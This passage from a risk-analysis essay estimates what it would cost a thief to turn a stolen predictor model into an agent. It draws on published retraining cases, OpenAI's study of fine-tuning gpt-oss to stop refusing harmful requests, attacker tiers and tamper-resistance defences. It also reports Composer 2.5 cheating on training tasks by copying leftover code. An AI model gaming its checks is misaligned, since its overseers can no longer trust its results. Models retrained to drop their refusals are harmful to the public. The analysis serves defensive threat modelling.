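The companies with the best predictors also tend to do the most agent training, because they have more computing power, more researchers and better data for both stages. This would produce a correlation between loss and ability even if loss had no effect on ability. For example, three companies might have models with losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and give them one, two and three units of RL respectively. If each unit added 10 points to a model's score, loss would predict the scores perfectly, even though RL caused all the differences between them.

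Ivanov's equation only partly removes this problem. The release date stands in for everything that improved over time, but two models released in the same month can have had very different amounts of RL. If the one with the better predictor usually had more RL, the equation's estimate of prediction's effect would include some of RL's effect.

Capability indices are also imperfect measures of agency. They combine tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with tests of longer tasks, and a better predictor could score higher on the first group without improving much on the second. Another complication is that developers now include records of agents at work in pretraining data. A model trained on many such records will predict code and commands better and will also be easier to turn into an agent, so the records could explain both improvements.

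A further difficulty with LawZero's Predictor is that its training score would instead measure how close its probabilities for statements are to the Bayesian posterior. No one has compared such a score with success at acting. A Predictor could be excellent at judging whether a drug works and mediocre at continuing a programmer's command history. Its perplexity on ordinary text would then understate its value as an adviser to a planner, but might accurately indicate how good a starting point it is for RL.

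A direct test would apply the same RL to several base models that were trained on the same kinds of data but differ in loss. The closest published comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but the figures don't include a version of GPT-4.5 trained the way OpenAI trained o3. Mowshowitz says that GPT-5.5, a later reasoning model, has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. However, OpenAI had probably improved its RL by then. If better predictors gain more from the same training, GPT-4.5 with o3's training should beat o3 by more than the 10 points that separated GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as chat models.

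## What outsiders have built from released weights, and at what cost

Nobody is known to have turned a stolen model into an agent, but companies do something similar legally. Some developers publish their models' weights, and other organisations train those models further. Like a thief, these organisations start with weights that somebody else paid to produce. Their reports are the best available guide to how much work it takes to turn such weights into a strong agent.

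### An agent from a base model

The closest case to converting LawZero's Predictor started from a base model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and training software, trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model that Z.ai had released. The work took two months on 512 NVIDIA H200 chips, including test runs.

The model was first trained to imitate about 6 million examples, many containing reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and then a smaller set that included tool use. After that, it was trained with RL on maths, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair.

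INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's finished version of the same base model, on all six reported tests. It scored 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 88.0% against 82.0% on the 2025 AIME. Outsiders with only the base model could therefore do at least as well as its developer. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when the RL ended.

However, all six tests measured reasoning or knowledge, so they don't show how well INTELLECT-3 acts as an agent. Senghaas and colleagues also didn't report the base model's scores, so we don't know how much the training improved them. Some of the skill must have come from DeepSeek-R1's examples. A thief could also train on examples from R1, because its weights are public too.

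### Agents from models already trained to act

Cursor, which makes a code editor, started with a model that was already a capable agent, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose this model partly by measuring how well several candidates predicted Cursor's own code. It trained Kimi K2.5 to predict more code, then used RL on programming tasks in the same scaffold that its customers use.

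| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2, tested by Cursor | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The improvement was largest on CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor engineers' own work and resemble the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the improvement almost disappears when measured against Moonshot's score for the original model. The training made the agent much better at the work Cursor had chosen and improved it less at other work. An improvement limited to chosen tasks would be enough for a thief with a narrow goal.

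Cursor used a lot of computing power to build Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the original model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor would therefore have used about three times as much as Moonshot.

For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from Kimi K2.5 and used 25 times as many artificial practice tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share of the computation at 85%, nearly six times Moonshot's. The model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose to 79.8%, and it came third in Artificial Analysis's independent ranking of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

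Cursor also tested on a small scale whether better predictors make better agents. It gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B different amounts of further training on code, then put all three through the same fine-tuning and RL. The copies that predicted code better earned more reward. This is a more direct test than the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, because the RL was identical. But it covers only three copies of one model, which its developer had already trained for coding.

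A narrow skill can take much less training. Ramp Labs, part of a financial software company, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller released model, into an agent that finds figures in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search* reports that the agent improved within hours of RL on 14 types of finance task, and that it ended up 4% more accurate and 27% faster than Claude Opus 4.6. Prime Intellect was advertising its service, and the comparison covers only this job.

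### OpenAI's test of how dangerous its model could become

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how dangerous someone could make the model by training it further (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not afford to train such a model from scratch.

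The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared the resulting models with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for "High" risk. For biology, the comparison also included released models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. Its biology scores improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On a set of outside tests, its average score was about the same as o3's.

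Training models for hacking made no clear difference. Every model failed every task in simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures happened because the models acted poorly, for example by wasting time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the trained versions had not reached the "High" threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR (2025) reviewed the study's method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

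The small improvement in hacking is weak evidence about how much training would improve a stolen Predictor. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively by RL, and Wallace and colleagues expected further training to add little to its general abilities. A Predictor with no such training would have more to learn. The hacking version also practised on only 264 exercises, and Cursor's results show that an existing agent can improve a great deal with more tasks and computing power.

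The test is also out of date, since released models have become much stronger. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst behaviour that realistic tampering could produce.

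Some developers have become more cautious in other ways. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The paper recommends that developers test what a well-resourced attacker could make a model do by retraining it.

### What the conversion costs

**Running the model.** At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 520 gigabytes. It fits on one server with eight H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the server costs about $12,000 to $17,000 a month.

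A planner adds little to the cost if its plans are short. Suppose it compares 1,000 options at each of 20 steps, using one 10,000-token query per option. Those 200 million tokens would cost $100 at Cursor's price for Composer 2.5 input tokens. A plan with 10,000 such steps would cost $50,000. LawZero has not said how large its Predictor will be, and answers that use the Explainer would cost more.

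DeepSeek put the compute cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the roughly $5.6 million it spent on training V3, the model R1 was built on. The other published cases give less detail, so some figures in the table are estimates.

| Training | Chip-hours | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
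| R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| INTELLECT-3 | Up to 740,000 | Up to $1.5–2.2 million (estimate) |
| OpenAI's imagined attacker | – | At least $1 million |
| Composer 2 | About 12 million | About $25 million (estimate) |

The INTELLECT-3 estimate assumes that all 512 chips ran for 60 days at $2 to $3 an hour. The Composer 2 estimate is much rougher. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on roughly 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. That took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and Cursor used about three times as many. This estimate also assumes chips that perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. Cursor used newer and faster chips, so its real cost may have been quite different.

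RL becomes expensive quickly when success is rare. Each step of INTELLECT-3's RL took about 1,500 seconds on 480 chips, or 200 chip-hours, and produced 4,096 attempts. An attempt therefore cost about 10 cents. If a model needs 10,000 successful attempts to learn from, the cost depends on how often it succeeds:

| Success rate | Cost of 10,000 successes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
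| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 billion |

Real training costs less than the lower rows indicate, because the success rate rises as the model learns. Still, a Predictor that made early success 100 times as likely would save a thief far more than the price of a server. Longer tasks cost more. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas INTELLECT-3's were limited to about 65,000.

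**Practice tasks with reliable scoring** are nearly free for maths and programming. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on about 70,000 problems in maths, code, science and logic, mostly from public collections, and has published its training tasks for others to use. It also stored more than 20,000 ready-made copies of software projects for the model to practise repairing.

Even these tasks need careful checking. The program that marked the maths answers rejected a significant number of correct ones, so the researchers had a second model check every answer marked wrong. Composer 2.5 learned to cheat on some tasks. When it had to rewrite a function that Cursor had deleted, it found traces of the original in a leftover file and used them instead of solving the problem. Cursor needed other AI agents to catch this kind of cheating.

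For many harmful goals, nobody has published practice tasks. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's resources and still described their data as small and incomplete.

The report on INTELLECT-3 lists 22 people. If each had spent six months on it at $300,000 a year, their salaries would have totaled $3.3 million, more than the estimated cost of the chips. Many probably spent less time on it.

Later users need fewer specialists because Prime Intellect has published the software it built and, since February 2026, has also sold RL for agents as a hosted service (Prime Intellect, *Introducing Lab*, 2026). Ramp used Prime Intellect's system for its spreadsheet agent. Uploading stolen weights to such a service would be risky for a thief, but the thief could run the published software on rented or privately owned chips.

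### What limits a small group, a company and a state

How far a thief could get depends on which of these resources runs out first. Few developers clearly describe the attackers they are worried about. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected attacker descriptions from twelve companies' safety policies and found that many use terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them. One of the more exact descriptions, from the company Magic, is of a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power.

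Zhang also summarises five levels of attacker that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, uses to assess the theft of weights. They range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second level is a single professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

| | Small group | Company or large criminal organisation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | For a few weeks | Affordable | Affordable |
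| Training compute | Enough for a narrow skill | Enough for a strong agent | Enough for many attempts |
| Practice tasks | Mostly public ones | Can build its own for computer work | Can also build large simulations |
| Skilled staff | One or a few people | A team of specialists | Several teams |
| What limits it most | Training compute | Practice tasks with reliable scoring | Feedback on goals that nobody can rehearse |

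With $10,000, RAND's lone professional could rent a server for a trillion-parameter model for 17 to 26 days. That budget would cover running a planner or a simple scaffold, but not serious RL. The best option would probably be to download an existing agent and use the Predictor as its adviser.

Small groups are also the least likely to steal the weights themselves. Google DeepMind writes in its safety policy, as quoted by Zhang, that the people who would gain the most help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a well-protected model. They could still benefit if someone else leaked it. Tse and colleagues warn that once a skilled team has modified a released model and shared the result, ordinary users can download it. They could do the same if someone turned a leaked Predictor into an agent and shared the result.

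A company could afford the chips and salaries that went into INTELLECT-3, perhaps $5 million in total. It could also build its own practice tasks for work on computers, as Cursor did. It would have as much difficulty as everyone else scoring work whose results a program can't check.

A company that sold its agent openly would also risk discovery. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, but users spotted references to the model and the company had to explain itself. Cursor had done nothing illegal, since it used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). If the weights had been stolen, the same discovery could have ended the business. Criminals and intelligence agencies would face less of this risk because they would use the agent in secret.

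None of the published costs is a serious obstacle for a state. A state could also train a strong model of its own, so theft would mainly save time or give it a better predictor than it could build. It still could not buy thousands of practice wars or elections to train an agent on.

### Weights that resist retraining

Developers of open-weight models have tried to make their weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. LawZero could try the same with the Predictor in case it is stolen, but the results so far are discouraging. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge. Some models do withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

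Even a perfect version of this defence would not stop a thief from using a planner, because a planner doesn't change the weights. A defence that made RL fail would push a thief towards planners and scaffolds, which are already cheaper than RL.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising defence, because the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available, but a user can still supply the missing information in the context. OpenAI used roughly half as much of some biological data to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores.

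This defence also conflicts with LawZero's design, because a Predictor that knew nothing about toxins could not help the Guardrail recognise a recipe for one. LawZero could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate model that only the Guardrail uses, but a thief might steal that model too.

### What a thief would have to do without

Moonshot and Z.ai want people to use their models, so they publish them in standard formats with instructions, and common software can run them immediately. For example, Prime Intellect's training software works with any model in the format of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A commercial partner ran Kimi K2.5 for Cursor during RL. Someone who stole only the Predictor's weights might first have to work out how the network is built and how to phrase a query. A thief who also copied LawZero's code would avoid most of this work.

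Every released model in these cases also generates text directly, whereas the Predictor would need about 16 queries per word. If each query cost as much as one word from an ordinary model, an attempt at a task could cost up to 16 times more than it would with that model. Repeating R1-Zero's RL would then cost up to about $3 million, up from $202,000, and only a company, not a small group, could afford the higher figure. Fine-tuning the Predictor to generate text directly would remove the extra cost, but nobody knows how much the fine-tuning itself would cost.

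The published cases probably make the work look easier than it is, because companies rarely report failed attempts. They may also understate what a thief could gain. Anyone can already download a strong agent, and the Singapore Consensus puts released models only several months behind the best private ones. A thief would therefore have little reason to steal a Predictor unless it forecast better than the released models, in which case the agent built from it might be better than any in these examples.
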